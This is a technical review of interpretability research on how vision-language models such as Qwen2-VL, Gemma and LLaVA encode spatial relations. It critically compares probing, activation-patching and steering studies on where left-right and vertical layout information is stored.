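Liao and colleagues tested 14 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and report the same contrast between horizontal and vertical in all the capable ones. Eleven of the 14 scored between 66% and 88% on left and right, and the other three, Gemma-3-4B, SpaceQwen-3B and SmolVLM-2.2B, scored close to 50%. Some of the scores are hard to reconcile with the label "prior" for the vertical answers. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 94.6% on above and below, so either the answers can almost be guessed from the wording alone or this model uses the image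 to some extent.

Whether a model uses the image also depends on the kind of question. On What'sUp, Qwen2.5-VL-7B distinguished "on" from "under" 99.5% of the time with the right photograph and 47.6% with an unrelated one. On 3DSRBench questions about the height of objects in real scenes, it scored 56% with or without the image.

Even for left and right, some errors seem to reflect a default answer rather than the image. Cui, Yang and colleagues compared models' answers to questions about everyday photographs with their answers to the same questions about a blank image. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 93.2% of the wrong left-right answers matched the blank-image answer, compared with 62.5% of the correct ones. In the 7B model, the shares were 65.8% and 49.9%.

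### Directional information that CLIP's score misses

One objection to this view comes from Kamath and colleagues' own results. The word "background" appears in 0.84% of LAION-2B captions, four times as often as all the prepositions they studied combined. They tested two CLIP models trained on LAION, using the What'sUp photographs that show one object in front of or behind another. Average accuracy was 52%, about the same as guessing, with captions such as "a cup behind a plate", and 67% with captions such as "a plate with a cup in the background". The image vectors therefore contained some information about depth that the test with "behind" did not detect. Kamath and colleagues did not see this rewording as a general solution, because they found no other word that was as common and as informative about position.

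Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found a similar gap for left and right. They tested ten CLIP-type encoders on subset A of What'sUp. When the encoders had to choose which of two photographs matched a caption, they were right 50.2% of the time on average. But a linear probe on the same image vectors was right for 65% to 94% of the photographs, depending on the encoder. Accuracy rose to between 77% and 99% when the researchers first isolated the part of the vector that changes sign when the photograph is mirrored:

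z⁻ = ½ [z(photograph) − z(mirrored photograph)]

This removes whatever the two versions share, such as which objects they show. The researchers then searched a million captions per encoder for a pair that would separate left from right. For nine of the ten encoders, the best pair still performed close to chance on new photographs. CLIP's image vector can thus contain the direction even if no ordinary caption can be used to detect it.

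This holds only for simple photographs. On the everyday scenes in Visual Spatial Reasoning, the probe scored between 47.5% and 52.7%, no better than guessing. The researchers also pasted two objects onto a plain background and swapped their positions. The pooled vector showed almost perfectly whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but in nine of the ten encoders it didn't show which object was on the left or on top. The view that models barely encode the relation is therefore often right for pooled vectors.

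The patch vectors, before pooling, still contain enough to recover the direction. To score "A is left of B", Mostajabdaveh and Zhou compare every patch with the names of both objects. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score is

score = (1/N) Σⱼ xⱼ [sⱼ(B) − sⱼ(A)]

where N is the number of patches, xⱼ is the horizontal position of patch j, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and sⱼ(A) is how well the patch matches the name of A. The score is high when the patches that match B are further to the right. With the corresponding vertical scores, this method identified the correct one of four arrangements of the pasted objects 81% to 99% of the time, without any training.

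Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, use a similar method and prove that some other scores can never distinguish "cup left of plate" from "plate left of cup", however good the encoder is. These are scores that ignore word order, or that compare patches only by symmetric quantities such as distance, which is the same from cup to plate as from plate to cup. The proof doesn't cover CLIP's standard score, which responds to word order but still does no better than chance on left and right.

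In both methods, the researchers supply the position of each patch and compare the two objects, so the patch vectors only have to indicate which object each patch shows. The results therefore show that CLIP's image encoder preserves enough information to work out whether one object is left of another, but not that it encodes the relation itself.

### How far the findings apply to current models

In most current models, the language model receives many visual tokens and the words of the question, rather than the pooled image vector and CLIP caption vector that performed badly. The analogy test and the main results of Garg and Shani therefore concern parts that a model such as Qwen2.5-VL does not have.

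Li and colleagues compared both types of model on the same left-right captions, which they balanced so that neither direction was more common:

| Model | How it scores a caption | Right image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | compares two vectors | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| NegCLIP, trained further on shuffled captions | compares two vectors | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| SigLIP2 | compares two vectors | 50.0% | 50.5% |
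| LLaVA-1.5 | language model's probabilities | 65.8% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3.6 | language model's probabilities | 74.8% | 49.3% |

LLaVA-1.5 is the most informative case because its image encoder comes from CLIP. Giving a language model access to the patch features makes the encoder's information about left and right at least partly usable, but the remaining errors show that access alone doesn't solve the problem.

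Some researchers still trace the failures of current models to their design. In *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) blame CLIP-style encoders and the practice of turning images into one-dimensional sequences of tokens. In *Where's the Chicken?*, Pyo and Chiang also point to architecture and training objectives, because the problem has persisted as models and datasets have grown. The evidence for a fixed limit is weak. When Alam and colleagues retrained versions of LLaVA-1.5, a two-dimensional position code helped on some tests and hurt on others, as Cui, Yang and colleagues note. InternVL3 numbers its visual tokens in a single sequence, yet its 14B version scored 88% on left and right in tests by Liao and colleagues.

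Recent models score nearly perfectly on What'sUp, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score collapses when it is given the wrong photograph. Together, these results rule out the claim that current models barely encode anything about left and right, but they leave open whether the models encode a relation between two objects or just the position of one. Cui, Prakash and colleagues provide further evidence by showing that editing the visual tokens changes the answer in five open models.

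The older finding still applies to image search that stores one vector per picture. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched 118,287 photographs for requests such as "a dog to the left of a sofa". They then compared 21 images that all contained the requested objects, only one of which showed them in the right arrangement. The ten encoders ranked that image first 4.5% to 5.9% of the time, where chance is 4.8%. Adding the patch-based score raised this to 36.5% to 75.3%.

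## The view that location is attached to the object's name in the question

Kang and colleagues propose that the objects' locations reach the final token through the words of the question. In the middle layers, the tokens for "cup" and "plate" each receive their object's location from the image tokens. Later layers then compute the answer from these word tokens.

In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Kang and colleagues also propose that the location is a vector added to the word's hidden state. When a circle is in the top left corner of the picture, the hidden state of the word "circle" would be its usual state plus a vector for that corner. They call this vector a spatial ID, and they expect the same ID to work for a cup, a plate or any other object.

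### The mirror-swap experiment

Kang and colleagues ran each model on a COCO-spatial photograph and on its mirror image, with the same question. They then used activation patching to copy hidden states from the mirror-image run into the original run, one layer at a time. They patched either all the image tokens, all the text tokens, or only the words for the two objects. If a model split a word such as "thermometer" into several tokens, they used the last one.

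Their measure of the effect at each layer is a version of the recovery ratio:

belief shift = [P(original) − P(patched)] / [P(original) − P(mirrored)]

where each P is the probability of the answer that is right for the original photograph.

| Hidden states replaced | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All image tokens | strong effect | fading effect | almost none |
| All text tokens | little effect | growing effect | strong effect |
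| Object words only | little effect | clear effect in a narrow band | little effect |

Almost any model that uses the image would give similar results for the image tokens and for the full text. In the first layers, the text tokens have taken in little from the image, and in the last layers they include the final token, which already holds the answer. The effect of the object words is more informative, because changing only those few states shifted the answer. The replacement states came from an ordinary run of the model, so they were no larger than usual. When Kang and colleagues replaced the same number of other words in the question, chosen at random, the effect was smaller.

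Their colour-change control is less useful because its ratios are too unstable to show whether the swapped states affected the answer. The raw change in probability would have been a better measure.

Another experiment comes closer to a proper control. Kang and colleagues made pairs of images in which two objects stayed in place but swapped colours, and asked about the colours. In their example, replacing the word "backpack" had no effect, as expected if its hidden state mainly adds the backpack's location. Across 100 such images, replacing the colour words changed the answer in the middle layers much more than replacing other words. They infer that a colour word stores where that colour appears, which the model then matches with the object's location. The word might instead store which object has that colour.

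### How to extract a spatial ID

To isolate the location vectors, Kang and colleagues pasted pairs of computer-drawn objects onto random natural backgrounds and divided each image into a 4-by-4 grid. They used 90 pairs drawn from 55 objects, in four sizes, and placed each pair in every combination of two different cells. This gave 90 × 4 × 16 × 15 = 86,400 images.

For each object *o* and cell (*i*, *j*), they recorded the hidden state *h* of the object's word at a given layer. They subtracted the object's average state over all 16 cells and then averaged the remainders over all objects:

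ID(*i*, *j*) = average over *o* of [*h*(*o*, *i*, *j*) − *h̄*(*o*)]

A made-up example with a 2-by-2 grid and hidden states of three numbers shows the steps. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers.

| Cell | State of "cup" | State of "plate" | Cup minus its average | Plate minus its average | Spatial ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (2.8, 1, 1) | (−0.8, 3, 3) | (−1.2, 0, 1) | (−0.8, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
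| Top right | (5.2, 1, 1) | (0.8, 3, 3) | (1.2, 0, 1) | (0.8, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Bottom left | (2.8, 1, −1) | (−0.8, 3, 1) | (−1.2, 0, −1) | (−0.8, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, −1) |
| Bottom right | (5.2, 1, −1) | (0.8, 3, 1) | (1.2, 0, −1) | (0.8, 0, −1) | (1, 0, −1) |

The average state is (4, 1, 0) for "cup" and (0, 3, 2) for "plate". The horizontal direction, the average difference between cells in the same row (right minus left), is (2, 0, 0). The vertical direction, top minus bottom, is (0, 0, 2). Subtracting the old ID from the cup's state and adding the new one moves the cup from the top left to the top right. The result is (4.8, 1, 1), close to the actual top right state of (5.2, 1, 1).

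Kang and colleagues plotted the 16 IDs from the middle layers of real models along the two directions, and the IDs formed a rough 4-by-4 grid. The hidden states of the words "left" and "right" were each closer to the IDs for the matching side. The IDs were much the same when the question was only whether the objects were in the image, so location information reaches the object's name even when the question isn't about location.

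The grid is only approximate. When Kang and colleagues varied the number of objects and their sizes, the two directions accounted for about half or more of the variation in the IDs, so a large part may be unexplained. In some models, the horizontal and vertical directions were highly correlated, so moving an object's ID to the right would also move it up or down.

When the cup is in the leftmost column of the image, the other object is further to the right in 12 of the 15 possible arrangements. An ID for the left side could therefore partly encode "left of the other object" as well as "on the left of the picture".

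### Why spatial IDs might arise

Kang and colleagues give a short derivation that connects spatial IDs to the position code of the vision encoder:

1. An attention head adds a weighted sum of the visual tokens to the hidden state *r* of the object's word: *r* ← *r* + *W*ₒᵤₜ Σₚ αₚ *W*ᵥ *x*ₚ. Here *x*ₚ is the visual token at position *p*, αₚ is the attention it receives, and the two *W* matrices are fixed after training.
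2. If nearly all the attention goes to the one token that shows the object, the addition is about *W*ₒᵤₜ *W*ᵥ *x*ₚ.
3. Suppose that this token is the sum of its content and its position, *x*ₚ = *s* + *P*ψ(*p*), where ψ(*p*) is the position code and *P* converts it to the token's format.
4. Subtracting the average over all positions removes *r* and *s*, which are the same wherever the object is. What remains is ID(*p*) ≈ *M* [ψ(*p*) − ψ̄], with *M* = *W*ₒᵤₜ *W*ᵥ *P*.

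Since *M* doesn't depend on the object, every object would get the same ID at the same position. A later layer could then compare the ID with the directions for "left" and "right" to favor one answer. This step uses the position of only one object, so it doesn't explain how a model compares the cup's position with the plate's.

Kang and colleagues' derivation needs stronger assumptions than the very weak ones they claim. An object usually covers several patches, and the model may also attend to the background. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder uses a rotation instead of adding a position vector to each patch, so any position component in its visual tokens has to develop in later processing. Kang and colleagues also extracted similar IDs for time from video models, including two that receive frame timing only as text. They conclude that IDs can arise without an explicit position code, in ways the derivation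 doesn't cover.

To test the connection, they fitted a linear map from position codes to the extracted IDs, using only the two or three main components of the codes. R² is the share of the variation in the IDs that the map reproduces:

| Model | R², two components | R², three components |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.458 | 0.854 |
| LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B | 0.610 | 0.869 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.605 | 0.903 |

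Kang and colleagues suggest that the three components represent horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre. The fit is high, but they measured it on the same positions they used to fit the map. They also didn't compare it with a fit to plain row and column numbers, which might do about as well. For Qwen2.5-VL, they computed the codes from a standard formula instead of reading them from the model, and this gave the best fit of the three. The results show that the IDs preserve the layout of the grid, but not that they come from the encoder's position code.

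### Steering the answers of 11 models

If later layers use spatial IDs, adding a different ID to the word for an object should change the answer. Kang and colleagues tried this on 100 COCO photographs, with questions such as "Is the bottle to the left or right of the plant?" IDs from the right side of the grid made "right" more likely and IDs from the left side made "left" more likely, whichever answer was correct. The effect was largest in the middle layers, as in the mirror swap. The IDs also shifted answers about whether two objects were near each other and whether one was between two others.

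They then steered 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, from the LLaVA, LLaMA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. For each COCO-spatial question, they chose the IDs most likely to reverse the model's original answer and counted how often the model's preference switched. The median switch rate across models was about 64%, compared with 29.5% for random vectors.

Kang and colleagues give the median as 64.4% in a figure caption and 64.6% in the text, and both figures remain in the published version. They also report an average effect of 43.6% above chance, although the median is only about 35 percentage points above the median for chance. The 43.6% may be the mean of the individual models' differences, which can exceed the difference between the medians.

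If a large random vector left a model guessing between two equally common answers, it would reverse about half of the model's answers. The median for spatial IDs is above 50%, so the vector's direction must matter as well as its size. However, Kang and colleagues reported results for the three layers where the IDs worked best and used the same layers for the random vectors, which favors the IDs somewhat.

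They also compared different words in four of the models. The table gives the percentage of answers that each kind of steering reversed:

| Where the IDs came from and where they went | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From object words, added to object words | 81.2% | 72.4% | 46.3% | 48.3% |
| From object words, added to "left" and "right" | 48.5% | 48.0% | 26.2% | 15.3% |
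| From "left" and "right", added to object words | 51.2% | 38.8% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| From "left" and "right", added to the same words | 18.8% | 6.1% | 29.8% | 8.2% |

Object words gave the strongest effect in every model, which supports the proposed route. But in the Qwen models, adding the objects' IDs to "left" and "right" still reversed nearly half of the answers. Kang and colleagues attribute this to attention, which spreads information between words. It could also mean that later layers respond to the direction at more than one kind of word. In both LLaVA models, even the strongest result was below 50%, so it is meaningful only when compared with random vectors.

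### How far the edits exceed normal hidden states

Kang and colleagues used very large vectors, scaling each spatial ID to five times the length of the word's own hidden state. They added this ID and subtracted the ID from the opposite side of the grid. The total change is ten times as long as the original state if the two IDs point in opposite directions, and about seven times as long if they are at right angles. The subtraction would roughly preserve the state's length, as Kang and colleagues write that it does, only if the two IDs were nearly identical, and steering would then hardly change where the model places the object.

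Language models typically rescale each hidden state before a layer uses it, so a change seven to ten times as long as the state leaves mostly the location vector and little of the original "cup". The 64% figure therefore shows that later layers can use a location at the object's word when it is exaggerated, but not that 64% of ordinary answers depend on that location.

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, tested smaller changes in ten models. They asked which quarter of the picture an object was in, and shifted the hidden state of the object's word by the difference between the average hidden states for two quarters. With the unscaled difference, the share of answers that moved to the new quarter was between 0.6 percentage points lower and 5.3 points higher than with random vectors. At five times that size, the shift raised the share by 1.4 to 33.3 points. The factor of five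 multiplies the difference between the two averages, not the whole hidden state, so the scale differs from the one Kang and colleagues used.

Wang and Xu also showed that the effect depends on the vector's direction and the word it is applied to. Vectors of equal length along the wrong axis changed the share by at most about 3 points, as did the correct vectors when applied to an unrelated word.

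Models may still use the location at the object's word, despite the weak effect at natural size. The image tokens still held the original location, so later layers could have read it from them again. A small change may also make the new answer more likely without making it the top choice among four. The mirror swap is better evidence that models normally use this location, because it had a clear effect with states of ordinary size, although it replaced the whole state and not just the location. Song and colleagues reversed most answers in three models by exchanging the two objects' location vectors, which independently supports the route through the words.

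The 29.5% rate for random vectors also doesn't measure how much of the answer bypasses the object words. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the left-right direction, so it dilutes the location but doesn't remove it. A more direct test would remove only the location component and measure how far accuracy falls. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that spatial IDs may be just one component of a more complex system.

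### Height and depth in LLaVA-1.5

Since the IDs form a flat grid, Kang and colleagues suspected that models use an object's height in the picture to answer questions about depth. They steered LLaVA-1.5-7B with IDs from different rows. The IDs that made "above" more likely also made "front" more likely and "below" and "behind" less likely.

The paper is inconsistent about how the words correspond to the grid. A figure caption pairs "above" with "front" and "below" with "behind", which agrees with the steering results, but a sentence in the text pairs "above" with "behind". The second pairing would fit many photographs, because objects further away on a floor or table usually appear higher in the picture.

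The experiment suggests that LLaVA-1.5 mixes up height and depth, but not that vision-language models in general represent space only as a flat grid. Kang and colleagues extracted the IDs from objects pasted at different vertical and horizontal positions, without varying their depth, so their method could not have found a separate direction for depth.

### Tracing errors in LLaVA and LLaMA

Kang and colleagues also used spatial IDs to look for the source of errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B. They read each object's horizontal position from its word and calculated

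deviation = measured gap − true gap

where the gap is the target's position minus the reference's. In both models, wrong answers came with more negative deviations than correct answers. Kang and colleagues conclude that the language model was following wrong location information, so its later reasoning was not the main problem.

A negative deviation doesn't always mean that the objects' order was wrong. If the target is on the right and the true gap is 2, a measured gap of −1 reverses the order and gives a deviation of −3. A measured gap of 1 gives a deviation of −1, even though the order is correct.

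To find out where the wrong locations came from, they blurred either the target or one of four other places in the photograph. Their measure simplifies to

sensitivity = lowest P(correct) after blurring another place − P(correct) after blurring the target

The value is negative when blurring another region does more harm than blurring the target. LLaVA's wrong answers had lower values than its correct ones. Kang and colleagues took this as a sign that its vision encoder had failed to detect the object. LLaMA's values were similar for right and wrong answers, so the researchers attributed its errors to the transfer from image to text, which happens after the encoder.

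This test has a weakness. When a model is wrong, the probability of the correct answer is already low, so blurring the target cannot reduce it as much. Sensitivity to blurring could therefore be lower for wrong answers even if the encoder had detected the object.

Kang and colleagues also inserted the correct IDs at the object words, this time using synthetic images. Inserting them in the first layer raised LLaVA's accuracy by 13.4%, but inserting them in the middle layers, where steering had worked best, hardly changed it. LLaMA gained only about 1% in the middle layers, probably in part because it was already more accurate. A correct ID supplies the location whatever caused the error, so LLaVA's gain doesn't show that the vision encoder was the cause. Kang and colleagues describe the diagnosis as preliminary.

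They had more success using spatial IDs as a training signal. They trained a small Qwen2 model on synthetic images and added a penalty when the ID at an object's word didn't match the object's location. After 3,200 steps, its accuracy on COCO-spatial rose from 77% to 91%, compared with 85% for the same training without the penalty. The training changed only weights in the last six blocks of the vision encoder, so the location information at the words became more accurate because the encoder improved. This fits the rival account of Cui, Prakash and colleagues, in which the language model's mechanism is secondary.

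## The view that the vision encoder supplies the layout across all image tokens

Cui, Prakash and colleagues argue that the language model directly uses a layout that the vision encoder has already spread across all the image tokens. The language model's middle layers build a second representation of the objects' order on the tokens that show the objects, but this normally has little influence on the answer.

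### Three objects in a row

Most of the experiments use simple drawings of three objects in a row or column. One set shows coloured squares, another shows coloured shapes such as a green circle or a black star, and a third shows everyday objects such as an apple, a key or a hat. The middle object is always the reference. For a row of red, green and blue squares, the model supplies one word to complete the sentence "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". Because the answer is a colour or an object's name, the model can't get it right through a habit of answering "left".

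For a more realistic test, the researchers made 1,074 composite images by joining pairs of What'sUp photographs that share a reference object. For example, they joined a photograph of a book to the left of a chair with one of a lamp to the right of a chair to make one picture of a book, a chair and a lamp.

The five models are Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2-VL-7B (predecessors of Qwen2.5-VL), Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Pixtral-12B. On the drawings, Pixtral got 55% to 63% of the answers right, while the other four got at least 96%. On the composites, accuracy ranged from 44% for Pixtral to 88% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The patching experiments use only pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly, usually 100 pairs per test and 50 for Pixtral.

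### The final token holds a position before it holds a colour

Cui, Prakash and colleagues began at the end of the process, by copying the final token's hidden state from one run into another. Suppose the original image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the right answer is "red", the square on the left. In the other run, the right answer is "brown", for a square on the right. The outcome in Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model has 28 layers, depended on the layer:

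- Up to layer 19, copying the state had no effect, and the model still answered "red".
- At layers 20 to 22, the answer changed to "blue", the colour of the square on the right in the original image.
- From layer 23, the answer changed to "brown".

At layers 20 to 22, the final token's state therefore encodes which position to look at but not yet the colour there. The remaining layers retrieve the colour from the original image. The other four models went through the same three phases, with the transition at layers 18 to 21 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-2B and at layers 22 to 25 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

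Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, had already found this sequence in Qwen2-VL-7B with a different task. The model saw several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, and had to describe the one left out. At the final token, attention heads in layers 18 to 21 mainly determined the position of that object, and heads in layers 21 to 27 retrieved its features.

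Assouel and colleagues also edited the keys of the image tokens, the vectors that determine how strongly an attention head responds to each token. They asked the model for the colour of a shape and exchanged the average positional difference between the keys of two objects. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of positions. The tokens that show the objects therefore carry usable position information in these late layers. The experiments did not establish where that information comes from.

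### Strips in the probe's predictions

To look for the source, Cui, Prakash and colleagues trained a linear probe to classify the tokens that show the objects as "left", "middle" or "right", then applied it to every token in the image. The probe also labelled the background above and below the left square "left", so its predictions formed vertical strips. For objects in a column, the strips were horizontal. They found the same pattern in the What'sUp photographs and in drawings on 15 realistic backgrounds.

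They also fitted a separate probe at each layer of the vision encoder. The table gives the average probability of a label on the matching square, on the background in the same strip and everywhere else. Guessing would give 0.33.

| Encoder layer | Gemma: square | Gemma: strip | Gemma: elsewhere | Qwen2-VL-7B: square | Qwen2-VL-7B: strip | Qwen2-VL-7B: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
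| 5 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

Cui, Prakash and colleagues suggest that the strips are a by-product of how each encoder marks position. Gemma's encoder adds a learned position vector to each patch at the start, and the strips are present from layer 0. Qwen2-VL's encoder encodes position only by rotating vectors inside the attention mechanism, and the strips take five to ten layers to form.

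The Gemma result also limits what the strips can show. At layer 0, no patch has received information from any other, so a patch of empty background can't contain information about the squares. The probe must be reading the patch's own column. When the researchers placed the squares along a diagonal, the strips became diagonal too, but a probe that combined row and column numbers would produce the same bands. By themselves, the strips show only that background tokens encode their place in the picture. The researchers' separate test with shifted rows of squares suggests that the encoder's output also contains the objects' order.

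### Swapping the objects' tokens or whole strips

The main evidence comes from an exchange of visual tokens between two images. The original has red on the left, green in the middle and blue on the right, and the second image swaps red and blue. The researchers replaced the tokens for the red square on the left of the original with those for the red square on the right of the second image. They did the reverse for the blue square.

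After the exchange, the sequence still has red on the left and blue on the right, and each token has its usual place and position id in the language model. But the encoder computed the red square's vectors when that square was on the right. If the language model relies on the encoder's position information, it should answer "blue" when asked which square is to the left of the green one.

Exchanging the whole strips reliably changed the answer, but exchanging only the tokens for the squares did not at any layer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, exchanging the strips changed the answer at the language model's input and at every layer up to about 24, by which point the information needed for the answer has reached the final token. The same difference appeared with shapes, everyday objects, What'sUp composites and realistic backgrounds. It also appeared with diagonal arrangements in Qwen2-VL-7B, the only model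 the researchers tested on them.

These results are good evidence that the language model uses directional information from the encoder. Cui, Yang and colleagues provide independent support, since mirroring only the encoder's position code usually produced the answer for the mirrored photograph. The claim that the background matters is harder to judge, because the two exchanges differ greatly in size:

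| Model | Tokens in the image | Tokens in two objects | Tokens in two strips | Share of the image in two strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL | 144 | 8 | 96 | 67% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 256 | 18 | 96 | 38% |
| Pixtral-12B | 225 | 8 | 60 | 27% |

In the Qwen models, each strip is twice as wide as the object, so exchanging two strips replaces two thirds of the image. Exchanging only the squares leaves the rest of the image consistent with the old layout, so the model has to answer from conflicting information. Replacing only the background, or the same number of tokens elsewhere, would show more clearly how much the strips contribute.

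Song and colleagues provide a useful comparison from other models. They patched in visual tokens from an image in which the two objects had exchanged places, and counted how often the answer changed:

| Visual tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5-8B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.9% | 69.1% | 51.2% |
| Only the objects and their strips | 34.0% | 11.6% | 5.1% |

These percentages are averages over all layers, including late ones where the image tokens no longer matter, so the effects at the best layers were larger. At those layers, replacing all the image tokens changed nearly every answer. Replacing strips had a much smaller effect, though still a larger one than replacing only the objects' own tokens. This supports the broader claim that the layout is spread across the image tokens, but not that strips contain most of it.

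### Blanking out an object

Another way to test how much the objects' own tokens matter is to erase them. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 614 What'sUp photographs and replaced the visual tokens for one object with an average token computed from unrelated images. They then asked the model to draw a box around the object or to choose among four relations.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, erasing the target cut the score for locating it from 84.5% to 19.6%, but accuracy on the relation fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Also erasing a border one token wide around the target lowered relation accuracy to 89.7%, while erasing the same number of random tokens left it at 94.5%. The model therefore uses information about the relation contained in the object's surroundings.

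Liu, Li and colleagues report that erasing only the object lowered relation accuracy by no more than 1.32 percentage points in any of their three models. But LLaVA-1.5-7B started at 24.8%, which is no better than guessing, so its accuracy could hardly fall further. LLaVA-1.5-13B started at 40.2%, which is also low, so only the Qwen result provides much evidence.

The object's tokens may still matter in Qwen, despite the small loss. The researchers erased one object at a time, so the model could still see the other one, and a block of average tokens on a plain tabletop may also reveal where the erased object was. When they instead prevented all later tokens from attending to the object tokens in any layer, performance on both tasks fell more than in any of their other tests, and more than when they blocked random tokens. The model appears to use both the objects and their surroundings.

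### Removing the encoder's layout

Cui, Prakash and colleagues next tested whether the language model could determine the order by itself. They replaced each object's tokens with those from an image that showed the same object alone in the centre, and replaced the background tokens with those from an empty image. The model still received the right colours in the right sequence, but the encoder had processed each object at the centre of an image. They did not try this on the What'sUp composites, because replacing tokens precisely is difficult in photographs.

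The table shows accuracy before and after the replacement:

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

The large drops in the first three models confirm that these models depend on the encoder's layout. Cui, Prakash and colleagues also note that accuracy mostly stayed above 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three objects, and infer that the language model partly makes up for the missing information.

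A better baseline would be 50%. The question names the middle object, so a model that rules it out has only two candidates left. The nine results for the Qwen2-VL and Gemma models average 52%, about what such a model would score without knowing the order. Qwen2-VL-2B's 19% on everyday objects is below both baselines, which suggests that the replacement damaged something else, perhaps the model's ability to recognise the objects.

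Patching gives stronger evidence that the language model builds its own ordering of the objects. With the encoder's layout removed, the researchers swapped only the object tokens between two runs. Swapping them at the input had no effect, but swapping them in layers 11 to 20 of the language model changed the answer. The object tokens must have gained order information inside the language model, where the remaining clues are each token's position id and its place in the sequence. That information was almost entirely about which object came first, rather than where each object was in the picture.

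The test includes only pairs that the model still answered correctly after the removal, so it may overstate how often this order forms. For diagonal arrangements in Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, between 18 and 46 of the usual 100 pairs remained.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues describe the language model's order as a backup, but it seems to help little with ordinary left-right questions. When Cui, Yang and colleagues removed the horizontal part of the encoder's position code, accuracy fell to near chance. The models still got a few questions right for both the photograph and its mirror image. Mirroring the language model's position ids and token order together changed close to 30% of those answers, so the language model may contribute weakly.

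### Exceptions in Qwen3-VL, Gemma and Pixtral

In Qwen3-VL-8B, exchanging strips had no effect at the language model's input but changed the answer from layer 1 onwards, probably because this model's first few layers also receive features from the vision encoder. The language model's own order appeared much later, in layers 12 to 23. This model therefore still fits the account, although the encoder's information also enters after the input.

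Gemma-3-4B fits this view only when the objects are in a row. When they were in a column, swapping the strips in the encoder's output did not change the answer. Cui, Prakash and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the encoder's output lacks the objects' vertical order, and they found that the language model's middle layers strengthen the order of vertically arranged objects.

Pixtral-12B is the clearest exception. Exchanging strips had no effect at the input and changed the answer only in layers 8 to 17, where the effect was weak for most vertical arrangements. The language model's own order appeared in the same layers. Cui, Prakash and colleagues conclude that Pixtral's language model builds the order with little contribution from the encoder, and suggest that this explains Pixtral's low accuracy on the drawings.

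That explanation for the low accuracy is doubtful, because Pixtral correctly answered all of Song and colleagues' two-option questions about drawn shapes. It also scored 90% on COCO-spatial and 97% on What'sUp composites in two-option tests by Cui, Prakash and colleagues, even though a question counted only if Pixtral answered it correctly with the options in both orders. Pixtral may have had trouble completing a sentence in one word, or with the small drawings, in which each object was only 32 pixels wide.

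The conclusion about the encoder is also uncertain. Pixtral's strips covered only 27% of the image, compared with 67% in the Qwen models, and Song and colleagues found strips particularly ineffective in Pixtral. Exchanging a larger part of the image might have changed the answer in earlier layers.

### Strengthening the layout in everyday photographs

The researchers can't make matched pairs from everyday photographs, so they used steering to test whether the account also holds for these images. They added the directions learned by the position probes to every visual token at the language model's input, with a strength between 1 and 15. This method, which they call amplification, doesn't require knowing the objects' locations or the spatial direction in question. They tested it on questions the model had originally answered incorrectly.

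On COCO-spatial, amplification corrected 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's failures and 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 9.6% and 13.1% for random directions. These figures use whichever strength worked best for each question, which requires already knowing the right answer. The rates are lower when one strength is used for all questions. In the strictest version, the researchers chose the strength using some of the failures and measured the effect on the rest. The table gives the share of failures each method corrected, with the rate for random directions in brackets. The last row combines horizontal and vertical questions for COCO-spatial.

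| How the researchers chose the strength | COCO-spatial, Gemma | COCO-spatial, Qwen | What'sUp, Gemma | What'sUp, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each question | 40.2% (9.6%) | 54.5% (13.1%) | 68.0% (23.2%) | 47.7% (13.5%) |
| Best single strength | 26.8% (7.7%) | 42.6% (13.1%) | 55.2% (19.1%) | 43.2% (9.9%) |
| Chosen on other failures | 24.2% (11.3%) | 34.6% (17.3%) | 58.2% (12.7%) | 45.5% (0.0%) |

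The strictest test on COCO-spatial was small, with 62 failures for Gemma and 52 for Qwen. The probe directions corrected between 22% and 38% of failures when horizontal and vertical questions were counted separately. On Gemma's horizontal questions, they corrected 9 of 41 failures, barely more than the 7 that random directions corrected.

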